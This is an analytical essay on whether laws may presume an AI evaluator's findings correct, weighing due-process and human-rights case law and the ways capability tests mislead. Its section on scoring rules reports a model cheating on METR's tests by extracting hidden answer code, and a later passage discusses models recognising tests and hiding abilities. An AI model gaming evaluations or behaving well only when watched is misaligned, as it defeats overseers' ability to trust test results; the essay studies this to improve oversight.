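A legislature that wants an AI finding to carry more weight than the general law gives it must write its own presumption, and constitutional and human-rights law limits what it can write. Suppose Congress passed a bill containing the sentence "A CAISI finding is presumed correct", and a regulator relied on it to restrict a model. The developer could argue that the sentence violates the Fifth Amendment, under which the federal government may not take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. (The Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states.)

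A drafter can test the clause by asking, in order, whether the basic fact is good evidence of the presumed fact, whether the developer has a real chance to rebut it, who has to persuade the tribunal, and whether the outcome is a punishment. This order saves work because a presumption with no factual basis fails however generous the hearing is. The last question matters because a clause that passes the first three checks in a civil case may still fail in a prosecution.

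### Does the basic fact support the presumed fact?

The US test comes from *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad Company v. Turnipseed* (1910), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that treated any injury from a running train as prima facie evidence of the railway's negligence. The foreman of a track repair crew had been standing aside to let a train pass when it derailed and a car fell on him. The Court required "some rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed, and thought it reasonable to infer from a derailment that somebody had been careless with the track or the train. The railway only had to produce some evidence to the contrary, and the jury would then decide the question on all the evidence.

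The Supreme Court struck down Georgia's version in *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929). Mary Henderson's husband died when a train hit his truck at a crossing. State law presumed that the railway had been negligent in every way she alleged, even though her allegations contradicted one another. She claimed that the engineer had failed to keep a lookout, that he had seen the truck and not stopped, and that his eyesight was too poor for him to have seen it in time. The Court observed that nobody can tell from the mere fact of a crossing collision whether the railway, the driver or neither was to blame. It also objected that jurors could weigh the presumption as if it were evidence, so that the railway lost unless its witnesses outweighed it. The first objection still holds, but the second has lost much of its force because the Court now generally lets civil statutes shift the burden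 of persuasion.

Congress had better evidence for the presumptions it wrote for coal miners. If a miner had black lung disease and had worked in the mines for ten years, the law presumed that the work had caused it. Mine operators objected that the rule ignored how dusty each mine was. The Court upheld the rule in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976). Doctors agreed that the risk grew with both the amount of dust and the years of exposure, and Congress had heard medical evidence that the disease was noticeably common after ten years. The Court did not require more mathematical precision, and it said judges should give weight to a legislature's ability to gather evidence on technical subjects.

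This standard is easy to meet, and the CAISI clause would meet it for raw test results and probably for modest inferences about capability. Inferring that a model can attack a weakly defended network because it finished "The Last Ones" is like inferring carelessness from a derailment. Inferring from the same result that the model can shut down a national power grid is closer to the Georgia presumption, since the test gives little information about whether it can.

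The clause fails if "finding" includes a judgment that a model is too dangerous to release, because that is a policy choice, which a test result cannot prove. The simplest fix is to list the kinds of finding the presumption covers.

### Can the developer really rebut it?

Some statutes set a condition but bar people from proving that they meet it. Connecticut charged out-of-state students higher university fees and fixed each student's residency status for the whole degree at the time of application. Margaret Kline applied from California, married a lifelong Connecticut resident and settled in the state with him. She had a home and a driving licence there and was registered to vote, but none of this could change her status.

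In Vlandis v. Kline (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Kline. It held that a state that claimed to set tuition by residence could not rely on a permanent presumption of nonresidence that was "not necessarily or universally true in fact" when it could reasonably find out where a student lived. Connecticut had argued that individual inquiries would be expensive and difficult, but it had already adopted workable criteria after losing in the lower court.

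Read broadly, Vlandis would threaten almost every bright-line rule, and the Court soon retreated. Weinberger v. Salfi (1975) concerned a Social Security rule that denied certain survivors' benefits unless the marriage had lasted nine months before the worker died. Congress wanted to deter people from marrying dying workers to collect benefits. Concetta Salfi's husband had seemed healthy at their wedding and died of heart trouble less than six months later, so her marriage was probably not the kind Congress had in mind. The Court upheld the rule anyway. It feared that extending Vlandis would create "a virtual engine of destruction" for ordinary laws, including filing deadlines, and it reasoned that Congress could rationally prefer a rough rule to the expense of investigating each marriage.

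The Court distinguished the two cases because Connecticut claimed to be concerned with residence but excluded evidence of it, whereas the Social Security Act set an objective condition that Salfi was free to prove she met. In Elkins v. Moreno (1978), the Court confirmed that Vlandis applies only to the first situation. It had reached a similar result in 1976 with the coal miners' statute, which irrebuttably presumed that a miner was totally disabled if an X-ray showed the advanced form of the disease. The Court treated this presumption as a rule that miners with advanced disease receive benefits, which Congress could have enacted without mentioning disability.

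A drafter can therefore ban the release of any model that finishes The Last Ones unless the developer has an approved security plan. A ban on "dangerous" models that makes a CAISI finding conclusive proof of danger is riskier, though it might cover the same models.

The draft clause does not bar contrary evidence, and courts normally read "presumed" to allow it, so the clause passes this check as written. Congress could even limit the contrary evidence. In the black lung case, the statute forbade officials to reject a miner's claim solely because his X-ray was clear, though they could still consider the X-ray together with other evidence. Congress had learned of a study of about 200 miners whose X-rays showed no disease, but autopsies found it in a quarter of them. Because X-rays could miss the disease, Congress had to decide who should bear the risk of error, and the U.S. Supreme Court let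 it favour the miners.

A developer's test in which its model fails to break into a network is weak evidence that the model can't do so, just as a clear X-ray is weak evidence that a patient has no disease. Congress could therefore probably provide that such a test does not by itself rebut a CAISI finding. A law that also excluded evidence that CAISI's own test was faulty would be harder to defend, because the developer would have no realistic way to answer the finding. The same problem arises if the developer never sees the logs of CAISI's test.

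### Who has to persuade the tribunal?

The closest US precedent for the CAISI clause concerns pension funds. Under a 1980 statute, an employer that leaves a pension fund shared by several companies must pay part of any shortfall. The fund's trustees decide whether the employer has left and how much it owes. If the employer disputes the bill, the case goes to a neutral arbitrator, who must treat the trustees' decision as "presumed correct".

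The trustees of a Californian construction workers' fund billed Concrete Pipe about $268,000. The company replied that it had actually left the fund in 1979, before the statute took effect, and that the trustees were biased. It had good reasons to suspect bias. The trustees had a legal duty to protect the fund, and they might be personally liable if their own earlier mistakes left it short. A union had appointed half of them, and contractors' associations to which Concrete Pipe did not belong had appointed the rest. Employers who stayed in the fund would pay less if those who left paid more.

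In Concrete Pipe and Products v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the trustees were biased and still upheld the system. It first distinguished enforcement from adjudication. The trustees had held no hearing and questioned no witnesses. They had sent a demand, as a prosecutor brings a charge, and an enforcer need not be as neutral as a judge. The system's validity depended on whether the neutral arbitrator could decide the case independently.

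That depended on a badly drafted sentence, which required the employer to show "by a preponderance of the evidence" that the trustees' decision was "unreasonable or clearly erroneous". Justice Souter called the combination incoherent because the first phrase sets a burden of persuasion, while the second is the language of deference that appeal courts use when they review a trial judge.

The Court read the statute as only shifting the burden of persuasion, which was "constitutionally unremarkable". It thereby avoided the substantial due process question that would arise if the arbitrator had to defer to biased trustees' findings even when they were probably wrong. The company still lost because the arbitrator had decided the disputed facts for himself, though he reduced the bill to about $190,000 on other grounds.

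Under this distinction, a clause presuming CAISI's findings valid is compatible with due process and fair-trial rights if an independent tribunal hears the evidence afresh and the developer has to show that the finding is probably wrong. Its compatibility is in doubt if the tribunal must uphold any reasonable finding. Requiring the developer to provide clear and convincing evidence creates a similar difficulty, because the tribunal would have to accept some findings it thought were probably wrong. Patent law allows this, but a patent challenger is attacking another company's property, while the developer is defending its own.

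The Court was less concerned about a second presumption, which covered the calculations of the fund's actuary. An employer could overcome it only by showing that no reasonable actuary would have accepted the methods used. The Court trusted actuaries partly because they answer to professional standards. It also trusted them because the statute applied the same test of reasonableness to the assumptions they used to check whether the fund had enough money, so an actuary who exaggerated a departing employer's debt might make the whole fund look underfunded.

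A CAISI evaluator doesn't yet deserve the same deference as the actuary, because people who test frontier models have no licensing body and still disagree about basic methods, such as how many attempts a model should get. But a legislature could copy the second safeguard by requiring CAISI to use one protocol for every developer's models. If CAISI then made a test too harsh in order to catch one company, the test would catch the others too.

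#### When the restriction affects speech

Concrete Pipe had money at stake, and the Court said that outside criminal law the burden of persuasion seldom raises a constitutional issue. Speech is an exception. In Speiser v. Randall (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California procedure that made veterans prove they did not advocate overthrowing the government before they could claim a tax exemption. The Court reasoned that people who feared they could not prove their innocence would keep quiet.

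A federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. No Supreme Court decision extends that protection to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and a regulator could argue that weights are a working tool that communicates nothing to a reader. But a clause requiring a developer to prove its model safe before publishing the weights would face a First Amendment challenge, while a clause about selling access to a hospital or a bank might not.

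#### When the agency writes the rule itself

If Congress doesn't pass the clause, the Commerce Department might try to adopt it as a regulation. Section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies work, would then be an obstacle. In formal hearings, where a statute requires the agency to decide on the record, the section puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule or order, "except as otherwise provided by statute".

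Under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, a person claiming benefits won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the burden of proof in section 556(d) means the burden of persuasion, so the claimant had to lose in such cases and the department could not change this by itself. At a formal hearing, a regulator who wants to ban a model must therefore persuade the tribunal unless Congress says otherwise. But a developer applying for a licence is the one proposing an order, so it carries the burden even without a presumption. The choice between licensing models in advance and banning them afterwards can therefore decide who wins a close case.

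An agency may still shift the burden of production. The Department of Transportation did this for railway tank cars carrying hazardous chemicals. Its regulation presumed, in civil enforcement cases, that if a car arrived with a loose closure, the shipper had failed to inspect it properly. A trade association sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the regulation in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Transportation* (1997). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. Department of Transp*, the court found that the department had explained a reasonable evidentiary basis in the regulation's preamble and did not need to make specific findings in the record.

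The appeals court applies a stricter standard to agencies than the Supreme Court applies to legislatures. The basic fact must make the presumed fact so likely that it is sensible to assume the presumed fact until someone shows otherwise. A Commerce Department regulation saying only that CAISI is presumed correct would have difficulty meeting that standard, because it would attach the presumption to an institution. The tank-car rule attached it to a physical fact that inspectors had seen many times. A narrower regulation could presume that a model that completes a specified test can attack a specified kind of network, and its preamble could set out the evidence.

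### Is the result a punishment?

A presumption that is permissible in a civil case can be unconstitutional in a criminal one, because the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In Sandstrom v. Montana (1979), the Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of what they do. The jurors could have thought that the defendant had to disprove his intent. If releasing a model with a certain capability were a crime, the CAISI clause could not make the developer prove that the model lacked it.

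The defendant also has a Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against him. Massachusetts law made a state laboratory's sworn certificate prima facie evidence of what a seized substance contained. At Luis Melendez-Diaz's trial for cocaine trafficking, prosecutors submitted three certificates and called no analyst. The Supreme Court held 5–4 in Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009) that this violated his confrontation right.

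Massachusetts had argued that neutral scientific testing is different from an eyewitness's account. Justice Scalia answered that the defence didn't know which tests the analysts had run or whether interpreting the results required skills the analysts lacked. A later case in the state supported his concern. In 2012 police arrested Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts state laboratory who had reported results for samples she had not tested, and in 2017 the state's highest court threw out more than 21,000 drug cases because of her misconduct.

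A CAISI report would raise the same questions about harnesses, scoring and the evaluator's choices. The clause therefore fails in a prosecution, but it is easy to fix. The Court approved of laws under which prosecutors give notice that they will use a certificate and the analyst must testify only if the defendant asks. The logs may not need a witness in the same way, because several federal appeals courts have held that data a machine generates by itself is not a statement by a witness. A person would still have to show that the logs are authentic.

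Civil fines fall between the two. The right to confront witnesses does not cover them, but in SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud is entitled to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. That right may extend to fines under a new AI statute, depending partly on how closely the offence resembles an old common-law claim such as fraud. A drafter should therefore plan for the possibility that jurors will have to understand what "presumed correct" means.

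### The European tests

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing and requires that anyone charged with a crime be presumed innocent until proved guilty. The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself what counts as a criminal charge. It considers the label in national law, the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty, so a government can't escape Article 6 by calling a fine administrative. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of that size would very likely count as criminal under Article 6.

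European law nevertheless tolerates presumptions in such cases more than US law does. In Salabiaku v. France (1988), a man collected a trunk at a Paris airport, expecting a parcel of food from Zaire. It contained 10 kilograms of cannabis. French courts gave him the benefit of the doubt on drug importation but convicted him of smuggling, because customs law presumed that someone in possession of contraband was responsible for it. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It held that states may use presumptions in criminal cases if they keep them "within reasonable limits" that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had stayed within those limits because they considered the facts, including whether he could have known what was in the trunk, before convicting him.

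Janosevic v. Sweden (2002) dealt with official calculations. The tax authority audited a taxi operator, concluded that he had understated his income and added surcharges to his bill. The surcharges did not depend on intent or carelessness, so he had to show why he should be excused. The court regarded them as criminal but accepted the presumption, since Swedish courts could examine the whole case and cancel the surcharges. It still found Sweden in breach because the authority took about three years to reconsider its decision, and he could not reach a court until it finished.

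The draft clause would probably pass these tests if the UK enacted it for findings by AISI, as long as a court could hear contrary evidence and cancel the penalty. It would fail if a finding led to an automatic fine, or if a slow internal review by AISI could delay a court hearing for years.

In the hardest European case, as in Concrete Pipe, an interested body relied on its own finding. In 2007 the European Commission fined Otis, Kone, Schindler and ThyssenKrupp over €990 million for fixing the prices of lifts and escalators. The EU institutions had bought lifts from these companies, so the Commission sued them for about €7 million in a Belgian court, where EU law made its cartel finding binding. The companies objected that the Commission was acting as judge in its own cause.

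The Court of Justice disagreed in Otis (C-199/11, 2012). The companies had been able to challenge the finding in the EU courts, which could review both the facts and the law in depth. The Belgian court still had to decide for itself whether the cartel had caused a loss, and in 2014 it dismissed the Commission's claim for lack of proof.

Otis permits more than Concrete Pipe did, since the Belgian court could not question the Commission's cartel finding at all, but only because another court had been available to examine that finding fully. No court is available to examine CAISI's findings in this way. If a US agency bought access to a model and later sued its developer, a binding CAISI finding would therefore lack the safeguard that made the Commission's finding acceptable. A rebuttable finding would leave the court free to reach its own view.

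### Robodebt

Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, would have failed the first two checks. Officials treated the scheme's calculations as correct even though no statute presumed they were.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. The scheme's software divided that total by the number of fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The software would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights and treat her as having hidden her income for half the year.

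Averaging works for someone with steady wages, but many people on benefits have irregular wages. The tax record was therefore weakest as evidence of a debt for the people the scheme investigated.

The department then wrote to the person and asked for an explanation. She could rebut the calculation with payslips or bank statements, but these were sometimes from several years earlier, and her employer might have closed since. If she did not reply or could not find the documents, the department used the average and demanded the money. Before the new scheme, the department had obtained such records from employers itself and had checked only about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the new scheme sent about 20,000 letters in a week.

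Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt and that recipients had no duty to disprove one. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. An appeal by the department could have produced a public ruling that applied to everyone.

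The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

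A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging in this way did not comply with the law, but the cabinet proposal omitted the warning. The Commission heard from the families of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its 57 recommendations included giving people a clear route to challenge automated decisions and letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind them.

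Frontier developers have lawyers and engineers, so they're much harder to intimidate than someone living on benefits, but a university group or a small company that publishes a modified model may not be. The technical risk is also similar, because an evaluator that scores many models with the same software can repeat one mistake in every finding. If a developer proves that a scoring script is wrong, the evaluator should have to recheck every finding that used it and publish the result, whether or not other developers have complained.

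### Redrafting the clause

A version of the CAISI clause that would probably survive in an ordinary US civil case might read:

> In a civil proceeding under this Act, the tribunal shall presume that a test result or capability finding is correct if CAISI obtained it under a protocol published before the test. The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the result or finding is more likely wrong than right. The tribunal shall decide the matter for itself on all the evidence.

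The first sentence excludes criminal cases and judgments about acceptable risk. It also requires the regulator to prove that CAISI followed its protocol, even if the developer never replies. The second sentence avoids the pension statute's mixture of persuasion and deference. The third prevents a tribunal from upholding a finding just because it looks reasonable.

Congress could choose a weaker presumption. The developer can fairly carry the burden of persuasion on test results if it has the logs. For capability findings, a drafter could reasonably require the developer only to produce some contrary evidence before the regulator has to prove its case, because there is still little evidence on how well success in a simulated network predicts success against a real one.

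## What the evaluator must show before its finding is presumed correct

The redrafted clause protects a CAISI result only if CAISI followed a protocol it had published before the test. A court might well require something similar even if Congress left it out, because of a 1990s dispute over a seat-belt test.

### A failed seat-belt test

US carmakers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some of them in a laboratory. Standard 210 sets how strong the anchorages that hold a seat belt to the car must be. The tester pulls on the belt through an L-shaped metal block that represents a human pelvis, raises the force to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds, and holds it there for ten more. The standard did not specify where on the seat to place the block.

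When Chrysler tested its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus designs, it placed the block against the seat back, and it then certified the cars. NHTSA's contractor placed the block further forward to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking, and one rear anchorage gave way after about 24 seconds at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and its anchorages failed too, so nobody disputed the raw result. Chrysler still refused to recall the cars, arguing that it had followed a permitted procedure and passed. NHTSA sued to force a recall of about 91,000 cars.

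The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Chrysler in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*. Chief Judge Edwards (1998) held that an agency must give a manufacturer fair notice of what a standard requires before finding the manufacturer out of compliance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration argued that a recall is not a penalty, but the court answered that a recall takes a company's property just as a fine does.

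NHTSA could cite a general policy from 1991, which presumed that if a standard leaves a test condition open, a car must pass under every version of it. The court thought this far too general to tell Chrysler where to put the block. Edwards wrote that Chrysler could have satisfied NHTSA "with the exercise of extraordinary intuition or with the aid of a ...". NHTSA's own diagram showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had tested cars that way itself. The range of positions it now demanded came from a different standard, and its contractor's test didn't fully match even that range.

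In an AI test, the harness corresponds to the position of the block. Suppose a developer tests its model with no hacking tools and a small token budget, and the evaluator supplies a full set of tools and ten times the budget. If no published rule covered either choice, the developer could make Chrysler's argument. A regulation requiring a model to be safe "under all reasonable conditions" would probably not defeat that argument, since NHTSA's 1991 notice was about as specific.

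The court limited its decision to cases with no safety defect at issue. NHTSA may order a recall because a car fails a standard or has a safety-related defect, and it had never claimed that the Chrysler cars were unsafe. An agency that alleges a defect has to prove it. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (D.D.C. 1987), the trial court explained that prima facie proof requires a significant number of failures caused by the defect, meaning any number that is not trivial. The government sued over rear wheels that allegedly locked too early on General Motors' X-cars, and it lost. On appeal, *United States v. General Motors Corporation* affirmed that the government had not shown a defect across the whole class of cars.

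An AI statute could offer the same two routes. A regulator with evidence that criminals are using a model to break into hospital computer systems shouldn't have to publish a test protocol and wait before acting, but it should have to prove the danger in the ordinary way. If it wants its finding presumed correct, it should publish the protocol first.

### Six facts to prove first

*Chrysler* supports publishing the method and fixing the pass mark in advance. Other conditions follow from the rational-connection test and from the tax cases on "naked" assessments. Before a tribunal presumes an AI finding correct, the regulator should prove six things:

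1. The evaluator published its method before the test, in enough detail for a competent developer to run an equivalent one.
2. It recorded the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the harness.
3. It fixed the decision line beforehand, including how it would count ambiguous runs.
4. It has measured how often the test gives a wrong answer, or has stated a range and the evidence for it.
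5. The people who ran and scored the test had no stake in the outcome, and neither the developer nor a politician could change their conclusion.
6. It kept complete logs, including logs of the runs it discarded.

Most of this list should be familiar to evaluators. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its criteria include whether a report identifies the model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They also include whether the report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluator registered in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong. A regulation could adopt much of the checklist. But the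 standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report could meet it even if the test itself was bad.

The evaluator can publish the type of task, the tools, the token budget, the scoring rules and a worked example without publishing the questions. If the questions are public, developers may train on them, even by accident, and some questions about weapons are themselves dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party, which vouches for them in the report. *Chrysler* does not seem to require more. The company needed to know where the block would go, but it would have gained little from knowing which car NHTSA would pick.

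The decision line is harder to set, because evaluators have few examples to copy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes a long-term aim of deciding in advance which test results would put a model over each threshold. Until an evaluator decides this, a developer can fairly say it had no more notice than Chrysler did.

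### How test results go wrong

#### The harness

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a model has to learn without instructions, doesn't measure danger, but it shows how much the harness can affect a score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on one harness and 98.6 percent on another, both at the maximum reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At a lower setting, it scored 99.9 percent on the second harness. On the first, which is the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. If a law restricted models that score above 80 percent, whether it applied to Astra would depend on which harness the evaluator used.

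OpenAI had complained about the standard harness two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. The standard harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long.

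OpenAI wanted a higher score, but in a dispute over a dangerous capability it would want a lower one and might well defend the forgetful standard harness as neutral. A standard harness makes models comparable, while one built for a particular model better shows what a skilled user could get out of it. A test for danger should generally use the second kind, as long as real attackers could obtain something like it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, but the labels can easily get lost when others report the scores. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning that Sol had used the standard harness.

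#### The scoring rule

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

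| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. If a statute restricted models with a time horizon above 24 hours, an evaluator that had not fixed its rule for counting cheating beforehand could choose the rule that gave the result it wanted. Each rule is defensible. Counting cheating as failure may understate the danger, because a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown a skill that attackers want, but counting it as success overstates the model's ability to do the assigned work.

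METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert's judgment from partial evidence, and a tribunal should weigh it as such rather than presume it correct.

The same evaluation shows why an evaluator must also show independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR understood the review to be about confidential information, and the review did not change its conclusions. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A public evaluator that signs a similar agreement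 should not get a presumption for a favourable finding, however honest its staff are, because a court cannot tell whether the review would have changed an unfavourable one.

#### Faulty test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 16 percent of the whole set. One problem's tests rejected any solution that did not use a specific function name, which the instructions did not give. The audit also found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, evidently because they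 had seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct answers, while others check so little that incomplete answers pass. The best models had passed 80.3 percent of the 731 public tasks. If 30 percent are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

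These faults can make a test too strict or too lenient, and how an auditor looks for them affects which ones it finds. OpenAI's first audit started from problems that its model had failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. A developer contesting an adverse finding will naturally search for faults in the runs its model passed. The evaluator should therefore check a sample of both passes and failures before it relies on a test.

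#### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

A tester who makes little effort may miss what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability applies only to one test configuration unless it also describes the elicitation. It cites 2024 work by METR in which better elicitation made more difference on certain tasks than moving to a newer model. Averages can also mislead. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually report typical performance, while an early warning depends on the best a model can do with enough resources and help past incidental obstacles.

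A favourable finding is unreliable if weak elicitation may have led testers to underestimate the model's capabilities. Testers can also overestimate them by refining prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, because the model then scores higher than it would on new tasks. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for refining prompts and for final scoring.

Models can also often tell that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may then behave well because it is being watched, or behave badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. But the same paper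 also cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

A model's remark in the logs that it must be in a test is not enough to discredit a finding. Anyone who relies on such a remark should have to show that the model behaved differently because it detected the test, for instance by disguising the test better and comparing the results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly separates detecting a test from acting differently because of it.

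| Source of error | Makes the model look too safe | Makes the model look too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | It lacks memory or tools that attackers have | It has tools or access that attackers lack |
| Scoring rule | It counts a successful break-in as a failed run | It counts a shortcut as the full task |
| Test items | They reject correct answers | They accept incomplete answers, or the model saw them in training |
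| Elicitation | Testers make too little effort | Testers tune their prompts on the test itself |
| Recognising the test | The model hides an ability or behaves well for the testers | The model misbehaves because nothing is at stake |

An evaluator can usually check for the errors in the right-hand column, which make adverse findings unreliable, by going through the successful runs in its logs. The errors in the middle column, which make favourable findings unreliable, are harder to exclude because they concern what the model might have done under different conditions. An adverse finding that a model has an ability can therefore be presumed correct on less evidence than a favourable finding that it lacks one.

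### What ten runs can settle

Luck can affect the results of even a perfect test. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. If a statute restricted any model that would succeed at least half the time, these results would seem to put the first version below the threshold and the second above it, but either result could be due to luck.

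A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved the score. For a small number of runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, then:

- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31 to 83 percent. Both intervals include 50 percent, so neither result shows whether the model's true success rate is above or below that line. The two intervals also overlap so much that these twenty runs alone do not prove the later checkpoint was better at this test.

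With ten runs, the whole interval falls on one side of 50 percent only if the model succeeds at most once or at least nine times. With a hundred runs, 60 successes would be just enough, with an interval of about 50.2 to 69.1 percent. The hundred runs would cost roughly ten times as much, but still far less than a wrongly delayed release.

A legislature can make the evaluator's job much easier by choosing a different threshold. If the law restricts any model that can complete the attack at all, three valid completions are more than enough evidence. But ten failures in ten attempts can't support a presumption that a model is unable to complete it, because they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 28 percent. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, and an attacker can keep trying.

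These intervals account only for chance variation between runs. If someone left an administrator's password on the simulated network, all ten runs have the same flaw, and a thousand more runs would have it too.

### How a good test can be wrong half the time

Suppose 10 percent of the models an evaluator tests are dangerous. Its test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of its 180 adverse findings are right.

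Under the redrafted clause, a developer that could prove only these error rates would lose to the regulator, because it would have shown only that the finding is as likely to be wrong as right.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the evaluator tests only models that already look suspicious, and half of them are dangerous, 90 percent of its adverse findings will be right. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10 to 2 percent in the original example, with the other figures unchanged, raises the share to 83 percent. A second test would also help, provided it doesn't have the same faults as the first.

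Favourable findings appear much more reliable in the original example. The test clears 820 models and only 10 of them are dangerous, so a favourable finding is right almost 99 percent of the time. Those 10 could still do more harm than 90 unnecessary restrictions. If weak elicitation cut the sensitivity to 50 percent, the test would clear 50 dangerous models.

Nobody knows the true error rates of tests on frontier models, because nobody has a list of models known to be dangerous to check a test against. An evaluator can still measure some parts of its error rate by having two people score the same runs separately, or by having one team train a model to hide a known skill and seeing whether another team finds it. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), US federal judges already consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.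 A presumption gives a finding more weight than admission does, so a statute that creates one should require at least as much scrutiny of error rates.

### Is it too early for any presumption?

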